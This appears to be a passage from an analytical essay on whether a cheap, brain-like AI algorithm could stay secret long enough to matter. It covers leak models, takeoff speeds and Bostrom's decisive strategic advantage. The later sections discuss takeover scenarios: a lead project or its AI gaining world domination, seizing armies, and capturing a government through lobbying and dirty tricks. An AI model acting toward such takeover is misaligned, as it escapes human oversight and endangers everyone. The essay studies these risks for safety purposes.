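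Byrnes says that he has never trained a language model and that the comparison with brain-like AI is not strong evidence. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing ability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Such a fast decline would be hard to explain without many useful discoveries, though these could include better data. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objected that Byrnes should have counted reinforcement learning as an efficiency gain, because it lets a small model do what previously took a larger one.

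We may learn little from past methods about one that needs hardly any compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that even DeepSeek-V3, which its developer trained cheaply, benefited most from techniques that work best at large scale.

### The main objections

The simplest objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, but notes that some simple ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, took a long time to appear. A short mathematical proof can also take decades to find.

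Some of his critics suspect that researchers have already discovered what the cortex does. One commenter points out that several newer network designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, which might mean they have all reached the same ceiling. Another replies that the ceiling may be a limit of the whole approach. The existence of the brain proves that general learning is possible, but not that the brain's algorithm is very different from today's.

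Others expect language models to reach superintelligence first, but Byrnes thinks they never will, and says we will find out fairly soon. Early in 2026 he acknowledged that they could do more than he would have guessed, but still expected them to struggle with problems unlike anything in their training data. He also doubts that language models will discover the new algorithm on their own. If they do, it will probably happen at a large company with the best AI agents, and rivals with similar agents could repeat the search. The algorithm would then stay secret for less time than if a lone researcher with an unusual idea had found it.

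The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in a reply to Byrnes, argues that progress will be more gradual. He expects developers to build a poor version of the new algorithm first and to make up for its inefficiency with huge amounts of compute. He thinks somebody with a large cluster would have a system that could do much of the work of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He adds that the core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, yet developers needed many years to get from that core to today's models. Even AlphaZero, he estimates, would need 30 to 300 times as much compute to go from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best players.

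Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new method with language models, which would make its benefits appear sooner and in smaller steps. Byrnes replies that imitation would interfere, because a person who hears a puzzling remark asks what it means, whereas a system that learns by imitation starts repeating it. Greenblatt answers that people also learn a lot from each other, and that developers only need to find some way of using human examples.

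Another commenter argues that the brain's algorithm may contain something like 20 separate innovations, because evolution works by small steps that are each useful. Researchers might find a few of them, build something impressive, and then need years to find the rest. Byrnes thinks a system that lacked any essential part would do nothing that language models can't already do, so it would become impressive only when it was nearly complete. A further comment supports him with a steam engine analogy. Inventors improved the engine step by step, but somebody who copies a finished one piece by piece may find that it doesn't run until the last piece is in place.

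Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. This scenario is stricter than Byrnes's, which allows up to two years. Greenblatt gives about a 10% chance that AI will suddenly advance by at least two years' worth of ordinary progress before it can fully automate AI research.

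If Greenblatt is right, a developer will have to protect a long series of improvements while many employees work on them in a large data centre, as companies do now. Protecting a single discovery made by a small group would be a very different problem.

### How it would compare with today's methods

The table compares today's leading methods with the algorithm Byrnes describes.

| Property | Today's leading methods | Byrnes's algorithm | Secrecy would be |
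|---|---|---|---|
| People who know the details | Often dozens | Perhaps a handful | Easier |
| Hardware for training | Large data centres | About ten chips | Easier |
| Need for revenue | Strong | Weak | Easier |
| Length of description | One sentence to thousands of pages | Unknown, possibly short | Probably harder |
| Groups able to use it | A few companies | Tens of thousands | Harder |
| Size of the trained system | Often hundreds of gigabytes | Perhaps 30 gigabytes | Harder |
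| Help from published research | Papers on machine learning | The same, plus papers on the brain | Harder |

The number of people matters a lot. Thirty person-years spread over two years means a team of fifteen. If each of them has a 6% chance per year of joining a major competitor, as in the earlier calculation, the chance of losing at least one within two years is

1 − 0.94³⁰ = 84%.

For three people working for six months, it is only 9%. The 6% figure comes from large AI companies, and a few close colleagues who knew what they had found might behave quite differently.

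Ten chips would attract no attention from neighbours, electricity companies or governments. Byrnes also sees little reason for the discoverer to release anything. The group wouldn't need income to pay for compute, its engineers could better spend their time improving the system, and it might have safety or ethical doubts about selling it. He thinks the group may not use the system for its own work before superintelligence arrives. Rivals would have hardly any clues if the group released no product.

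A method that fits in the genome is simple compared with a brain, but it may still be too complex to remember. One commenter guesses that the part of the genome that codes for the brain is about a megabyte, which as text would fill a long book. But the central idea might take only a few sentences to explain, leaving details that a competent group could work out or look up.

Published research on the brain would help a rival most in working out details the discoverer had withheld. A team copying a brain-like algorithm could compare it with what neuroscientists have found in real brains, whereas teams copying AlphaFold 3 could not at first check their work against the original. The team could also complete a training run in weeks for a few thousand dollars, so it could make many mistakes and try again. Withholding details would therefore protect the discoverer less than it protected DeepMind.

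The finished system would be easy to steal too. If it ran on one gaming card, it would have to fit mostly in the card's memory, which is usually no more than 32 gigabytes. By comparison, DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Limits on how fast data can leave a server would do little to protect a file small enough to fit on a memory stick. A small group would also have less money to spend on security than a large AI company, and less experience with it.

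It is unclear how likely other groups would be to discover the algorithm independently. Researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex without finding its algorithm, which suggests that a second discovery in any given year is unlikely. But if the first group succeeded because of a new finding about the brain, other groups could use the same finding to discover the algorithm themselves.

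The algorithm would probably be easier to hide than today's methods while nobody suspected it existed, but much harder to contain once a rival had the main idea. A company whose method leaks today still has the advantage of its data centres, whereas the lead of a company that discovered an efficient general learning algorithm would depend almost entirely on outsiders not knowing there was anything to look for.

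### Would the discoverer want to keep it secret?

Academic researchers build careers on being first to publish. Those who overestimate the competition, like the biologists in Hill and Stein's study, have even more reason to hurry. Byrnes thinks progress towards brain-like AI currently depends on researchers who experiment with small models and post their papers and code online. These researchers would have to break their habit of sharing work to keep a discovery secret.

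Many of them also believe openness is good for safety. According to Byrnes, almost everyone he knows of who is trying to replace language models describes the work as a way to make AI more controllable, robust or easy to understand. He thinks they are sincere but mistaken. People who believe their method is the safe alternative have a moral reason to share it as well as a professional one.

Byrnes doesn't expect governments to stop researchers from publishing, because he can't imagine officials treating papers on small experimental models like nuclear secrets. He also recalls that the United States once restricted exports of an algorithm. It spread anyway, and courts found the restrictions unconstitutional.

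Fear of misuse could instead push the discoverer toward secrecy. Anyone who took the possibility of superintelligence seriously would see that publishing the method would give it to tens of thousands of groups, including criminals and hostile governments. A group that wanted time for safety tests would need secrecy, as would one that only wanted to become rich or powerful.

Investors can have a similar effect, because they usually want the company they fund to have something its competitors lack. But they also want evidence of progress, and the people who see that evidence may tell others about it.

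### What the groups looking for new methods publish

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, is the clearest example of secrecy. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) reports that SSI published no research in two years, and that for a long time its website had little more than a mission statement and a link for job applicants. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* reports that Sutskever says the company's work focuses on overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutskever was asked how machines might learn the way people do. He replied that he had many opinions, but that this was one of the ideas researchers could not discuss freely.

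Investors valued SSI at $32 billion by 2025, although it had no product. Nvidia put in more money in July 2026, after SSI gave it "rare access" to the secret research, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026). The deal shows that a company that needs capital may have to let outsiders see its secrets. SSI also differs from Byrnes's scenario, since it expects the deal to give it ten times as much compute. Either its methods need a lot of compute or Sutskever thinks they will work much better with more.

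SSI could not stop people from guessing what it was working on. In August 2026 Gavin Baker, one of its investors, said that the company planned to release its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at another of its investors, then said he had access to an unnamed new model, which he called the most important release of the year. Others repeated unconfirmed rumours that a smaller laboratory had made a breakthrough in continual learning, which lets a model keep learning after its initial training. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* described the rumoured method as updating the model's weights while it reads a document. The rumours may be wrong, or about another company. If they were right and about SSI, competitors had learned from investors and early testers what its model could do, and roughly how, before the company published anything.

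The company also has more than 50 employees, according to Globes, which makes it a good deal larger than the group that Byrnes imagines.

Other new laboratories are more open, though far from completely. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* gives figures from The Economist for 29 research companies founded over two years, often by people who had left large technology firms. They had raised a combined $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had a commercial product, and only slightly more than half had published code, often as a research demonstration. These companies have many different aims, and most may have nothing to do with brain-like learning. But the figures suggest that investors will fund long research without products, and that a discovery could stay secret for years, even at a company that publishes some of its code.

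### Would the discoverer recognise it in time?

Developers have no reason to keep a method secret until they realise it is valuable. Byrnes compares the early stage of brain-like AI to probabilistic programming, a branch of the field that does well on a few tests, has some commercial uses and enthusiastic supporters, and gets little attention from anyone else. He expects the algorithms behind superintelligence to look like this until very shortly before it arrives. Language models make the value of a new method harder to recognise because they can already do so much. A new system that wrote clumsy sentences and solved simple puzzles would look like a step backwards, even if it had learned from a tiny fraction of the data that language models use.

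Other important methods, such as the transformer and the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1, also looked less impressive at first than they later proved to be. But an early paper wouldn't necessarily start a race. Researchers publish thousands of papers on learning algorithms, and rivals would not know which one to follow. IBM's tables for DES were public for years without leading outsiders to the attack they guarded against. If a team published an early paper, then realized its importance and stopped publishing, it could still keep the remaining work secret. But Byrnes estimates that this work might take only a few people a year or two, or almost no time at all. As soon as rivals heard of the result, they could start from the team's earlier papers.

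Testing might not give the discoverer much warning. A system that keeps learning can fail a test today and work out the answer next week, so an early score could badly understate what it will be able to do. Byrnes thinks a single training run could possibly take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent, perhaps within the same week. In that case, the discoverer would have days to decide who could know about it, while the strictest security measures can take years to set up.

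## Could a secret lead last long enough to matter?

A secret lead can make the discoverer money, give it time to make a powerful system safe, or let it overpower all its competitors. Making money may take only days, and making the system safe probably takes months. Estimates for overpowering competitors run from weeks to several years. Whether a lead would last long enough therefore depends on how fast the system would improve as well as on how long the discoverer could keep the secret.

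### How much time would each purpose take?

Copying an idea takes time and effort, so whoever had it first can profit for a while even if nothing stops others from using it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, adds that the first to know that an important technology works can also trade on that knowledge. Suppose a group learns that powerful AI will soon need ten chips instead of a data centre, and expects chip makers' shares to fall. It could bet against those shares within days. Selling a product takes longer, but each month of lead is still valuable. A company that spends $300 million a month on compute and finds a way to save a third of it gains $100 million a month over its rivals until they copy the method.

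Safety work takes longer. Bostrom gives the example of a control method that takes six months to design, build and test after the rest of the AI is working. In a close race, a team that stopped to do this might lose its lead to a less careful one. Safety measures could also slow the system down. If a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, making up the difference would take about 50 months at the threefold yearly growth in efficiency used earlier. Bostrom thinks a developer might need to accept such a slowdown only until it found a better method.

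The third purpose requires a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines as enough technological and other advantages to achieve complete world domination. According to a reader's notes on the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), Bostrom thought that being months ahead with a strong superintelligence could be enough. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner suggested that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's military advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. Neither figure is based on measurement, because nobody has ever had such a system.

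### A simple model of secrecy

Suppose leaks and independent discoveries happen at random, but at steady average rates. Let a be the number of insiders times the chance that each one leaks the secret in a year. Let b be the number of rival groups times the chance that each one discovers the method in a year. The chance that the secret survives for t years is then

e^(−(a + b)t),

and its half-life, the time by which it has an even chance of being out, is ln 2 / (a + b).

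If ten people know the secret and each has a 2% yearly chance of leaking it, a is 0.2. Earlier calculations gave each insider a 6% yearly chance of joining a major competitor, so a 2% chance of leaking would mean that a third of those who joined one shared the secret. If four rivals each have a 10% yearly chance of finding the method, b is 0.4. The half-life is then ln 2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 1.16 years, or about 14 months.

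| Situation | a | b | Half-life of the secret | Chance that a leak ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 insiders | 0.2 | 0.4 | 14 months | 33% |
| 10 insiders, after an announcement that triples the rivals' rate | 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 months | 14% |
| 100 insiders | 2.0 | 0.4 | 3.5 months | 83% |

The last column is a / (a + b). Rivals are the main risk to a secret held by ten people, so a group that size gains a lot by giving them no reason to look for the method. In a group of a hundred, the secret is most likely to get out through the group's own members, and its half-life would be only about four months even if no rivals were searching.

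A rival that learns the idea still has to make it work. If that takes four months, about as long as DeepSeek took to publish R1 after OpenAI announced o1, the discoverer has a 50% chance of leading by at least 18 months in the first case, 10 months in the second and 7.5 months in the third.

All these rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI secrets. Assuming four rivals may be reasonable for a method that only the largest companies can use, but not for an algorithm that tens of thousands of groups could afford to train. If 1,000 groups began searching after hearing of a breakthrough, each with a 1% chance of success per year, the secret's half-life would fall to 25 days, even with only ten insiders.

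The model also assumes the events are independent. Leaks tend to cluster, because one break-in or one departing team can reveal a secret several times. Only the first leak matters, so if the same number of leaks come in bunches, the secret will usually last longer. Uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect. If a + b is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.0, the average is still 0.6, but the chance of keeping the secret for three years rises from 17% to 30%.

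Rivals also share ideas. If all four read the same papers and would succeed or fail together, they count as little more than one rival. With b at 0.1, the secret's half-life doubles to 28 months. But a newly published finding could bring all four close to the answer at once, and a secret that had looked safe for years might last only weeks longer.

### Weeks or years

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom describes its speed as the effort spent improving the system divided by the difficulty of improving it. In his 2014 book he argued that a project could complete a very fast takeoff before any rival began its own, whereas a takeoff lasting decades would give many projects time to catch up. If takeoff speed falls between these extremes, whether one project finishes before its rivals start depends on the usual gap between them.

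In a set of slides, Bostrom (2017) guessed that this gap might be a couple of years if developers shared little and a few months if they shared a lot, and would be zero if they shared everything. Epoch AI's four-month average gap between closed and open-weight models in early 2026 fits his guess for developers who share a lot, even though the leading companies had stopped publishing most of their important methods. But his guess was about the final stage of the race, and the four-month gap also reflects differences in compute.

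The next table gives the chance that the discoverer's lead lasts long enough for various purposes, counting from the day the discoverer has a working system. It uses the same three cases and assumes that reproduction takes four months.

| Lead needed | 10 insiders | 10 insiders, after announcement | 100 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (a takeoff of weeks) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 months (Bostrom's safety example) | 90% | 79% | 67% |
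| 1 year | 67% | 39% | 20% |
| 2 years | 37% | 10% | 2% |
| 4 years | 11% | Under 1% | Under 0.1% |

If takeoff takes weeks, secrecy hardly matters. Rivals would still be building their copies when takeoff ended, even if someone leaked the method on the first day. A simple algorithm might be much quicker to copy, but even if reproduction took only two weeks, the chance of a one-month lead would be at least 90% in all three cases.

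A takeoff lasting several years would make a secret lead much harder to keep. The researcher Tom Davidson predicted such a takeoff in a study discussed in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. He expected about three years to pass between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. To stay ahead for all four years, a discoverer would need very few insiders, uninterested rivals and a lot of luck.

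Byrnes's estimate of up to two years for a brain-like system falls between these cases. But Greenblatt expects the first version of a new method to be inefficient, needing perhaps 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts. If that is right, a small group might not have enough chips to use its own discovery fully. A large company that learned the idea could then overtake the group immediately, because it would already own the data centres.

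### Can one team outrun everyone else?

The first developer to build a superhuman system may not be strong enough to overpower everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, debated this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights could let one small team build an AI that improved itself, with each improvement helping it find the next. He pointed to the human brain, which is not very different from a chimpanzee's but gave people abilities that chimpanzees lack altogether.

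Hanson thought that ability comes mostly from a huge number of small pieces of knowledge and separate tools. No single team could produce more than a fraction of these, so teams would buy, borrow and copy most of what they needed from each other. One team might get rich, but the whole economy would speed up together, as it did after the spread of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution.

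Language models have so far fitted Hanson's view better. They learned from a huge amount of human writing, they needed large data centres, and several companies reached each new level of ability within months of each other. According to *Foom & Doom 1*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a gradual takeoff, has cited Yudkowsky's expectation of a small group as evidence of Yudkowsky's poor judgement. Byrnes still expects a small group, and he thinks a new kind of AI would be so easy to improve that takeoff would be fast even if the system did no research on itself.

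In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Christiano argued that a team with a $1 billion budget that became 10,000 times as productive would still account for only a modest share of world output. At 1,000 times, it would be smaller than the world's armed forces. Another commenter objected that the team needn't outproduce the world, because it could steal what others had made or gain control of a few armies. Christiano thought it more likely that somebody would take the team's assets by force. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in ability could give its owner a decisive advantage, particularly if it took most of the world by surprise.

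Secrecy is more important than the length of the lead alone would suggest. If governments knew of a breakthrough, they could pass laws, start their own projects or seize the discoverer's computers, and the seizure might take only a few days. A group nobody had heard of would face none of this until it acted.

The same reading group discussed the conquests of Mexico and Peru, in which a few hundred Spaniards defeated empires of millions. Some members thought this showed what a small group can do with better technology. Others replied that the Spaniards had accidentally brought deadly diseases and that many local rebels had joined them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, answered that a powerful AI could find allies too, for example by advising one side in a war.

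### Is a modest lead enough in a gradual takeoff?

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a decisive advantage doesn't require a sudden jump. He accepted Christiano's prediction that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still gave at least a 30% chance that one project would get far enough ahead to take over the world if it chose to.

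He borrowed the Elo rating from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the most powerful country would have had a 400-point advantage over the entire world as it was 30 years earlier. For instance, the best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived. If a 30-year lead was enough then, and progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of three years to about four months should be enough.

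Kokotajlo imagined a way for a project to get that far ahead without inventing more than all the others combined. In his scenario, many projects each choose whether to publish their discoveries or hoard them. Everyone can use the published ones, but only the leader can also use its own hoard, so it always has the most to work with. Investors could fund it for about five years, and he expected leaks and spying to become only slightly more common even as research sped up enormously. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first atomic bomb.

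He thought a coalition of other projects against the leader would be harder to form than a trade embargo, because AI research depends more on a few talented people talking face to face. And a successful coalition would itself be a project with a large lead.

Kokotajlo later explained a mistake in this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time. Suppose a project has 100 ideas that its rivals lack, and each rival finds 100 ideas a year. The project is a year ahead. If everyone begins to work ten times as fast, the same 100 ideas give it a lead of only 1.2 months.

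Faster progress would also shrink the lead needed for world domination, but the project would be no closer to having it. Kokotajlo thought a 30-year lead was necessary during the Industrial Revolution, so a project 3 years ahead has a tenth of what it needs. If progress were ten times as fast, the same secret ideas would give it a 0.3-year lead when it needed 3 years, which is still a tenth. To keep a 3-year lead, it would have to collect ten times as many secret ideas. Kokotajlo concluded that this would be almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

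Even so, he thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead. He also doubted that the company would need to defeat a government in a war, because it could gain control of one through lobbying, activism and dirty tricks, with the help of its AI. Christiano had by then agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he did not think a company could.

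The survival model can quantify Kokotajlo's point about leaks. With ten insiders and four rivals, the chance of keeping the secret is 17% over three years but 84% over 0.3 years, so a fast takeoff helps the discoverer by leaving less time for accidents. That holds only if rivals search at today's speed. If AI made all four ten times as fast, b would rise from 0.4 to 4, and the chance of keeping the secret for 0.3 years would fall to 28%.

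### Do leads compound?

The discoverer might use its own AI to do research and so keep extending its lead. Epoch AI expects this to favour the leading companies within a few years. In April 2026 it judged that the boost to their research was so far perhaps noticeable but not game-changing.

Whether the lead then grows depends on where the boost comes from. If any developer that reaches a given level of ability gets the same boost, the lead stays the same length in time. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars speeding up along a motorway slip road, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes each point three seconds after the first. Likewise, if the pace of research doubled every six months, a developer six months ahead would always be working twice as fast as its rival but would stay only six months ahead.

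A lead would keep growing if the leader had a permanent advantage, such as more chips to run its AI researchers. If it progressed twice as fast as its rival, its lead would grow every year by a year of the rival's progress. A large AI company might have such an advantage, but the small group that Byrnes describes probably would not, because many of its rivals would have more chips.

A third possibility is that most of the leader's progress comes from outside. Kokotajlo imagines a project that makes 10% of its discoveries itself and takes the other 90% from public research. He compares public research to a strong wind pushing both cars. As the wind gets stronger, the distance between the cars increases slightly, but the time between them shrinks a lot.

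A developer that kept its system entirely secret would at least prevent rivals from using it, but they would still have their own AI. If existing language models made rivals three times as likely to find the method each year, the half-life of the secret in the example would fall from 14 months to 6, the same drop as after an announcement.

Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about how much AI systems that do AI research would speed up progress. Byrnes (2025) thinks an AI capable of excellent AI research would already be superhuman at nearly everything else, so its research would only shorten the last part of an already short takeoff. Greenblatt, in his reply, expects improvement to become slow and expensive near the level of the best people. He guesses that ten times as much compute would then improve a system by about 1.2 standard deviations, roughly the difference between an average person and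 someone better than 88% of people. If he is right, a small group would soon need far more chips to keep improving its AI.

A reader of Kokotajlo's retraction suggested that a project's power depends on how many ideas it has that others lack, rather than how many months it is ahead. Kokotajlo replied that this might be right. If it is, a constant six-month lead becomes more dangerous as research speeds up, because the gap in ability between leader and follower keeps growing.

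### Spending the lead on caution

If the developer that made the breakthrough cared about safety, it could deliberately use up its lead by testing each step before taking the next. Byrnes thinks this would require excellent secrecy and one group far ahead of the others, and would slow takeoff by "months, at best, not years". He thinks getting from a promising system to superintelligence would take so little work and compute that any rival with the idea could soon catch up. He doesn't expect any developer to show this much restraint.

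A lead of a few months might still be useful. Bostrom's later work, as described in Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, suggests that safety research would advance fastest soon after a powerful system existed, when researchers had one to study. Progress would then slow, so a pause of weeks to months could capture much of the benefit. Byrnes is less hopeful because he considers making such a system safe a hard conceptual problem. He thinks that by the time the AI could help solve it, inventing superintelligence would be much easier for that AI.

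The discoverer also wouldn't know how much of its lead was left, because a rival that had obtained the secret would have good reason to keep quiet. In the example with ten insiders, after six months there is a 26% chance that a rival has the idea, and after a year there is a 33% chance that one has a working system. A cautious group might stop testing too early because it feared a rival that didn't exist, or keep testing after a rival had passed it.

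Secrecy makes safety work harder too. Outside researchers cannot test the system, look for mistakes in the control method or prepare defences unless the discoverer tells them about it. But telling them adds insiders, and going from 10 insiders to 100 cuts the chance of a one-year lead from 67% to 20%. Bostrom favours letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans, which can be done without publishing the source code.

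Kokotajlo no longer relies on one project getting far ahead. According to Lawfare, his group's recent proposal, "AI 2040", calls for the United States and China to be extremely open with each other about their AI research. *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two countries would regulate AI jointly, because either might fear that slowing down alone would give the other a dangerous advantage. Such an agreement is easier to enforce when training powerful AI requires large data centres, which inspectors can find, than when a group can train it on ten chips.
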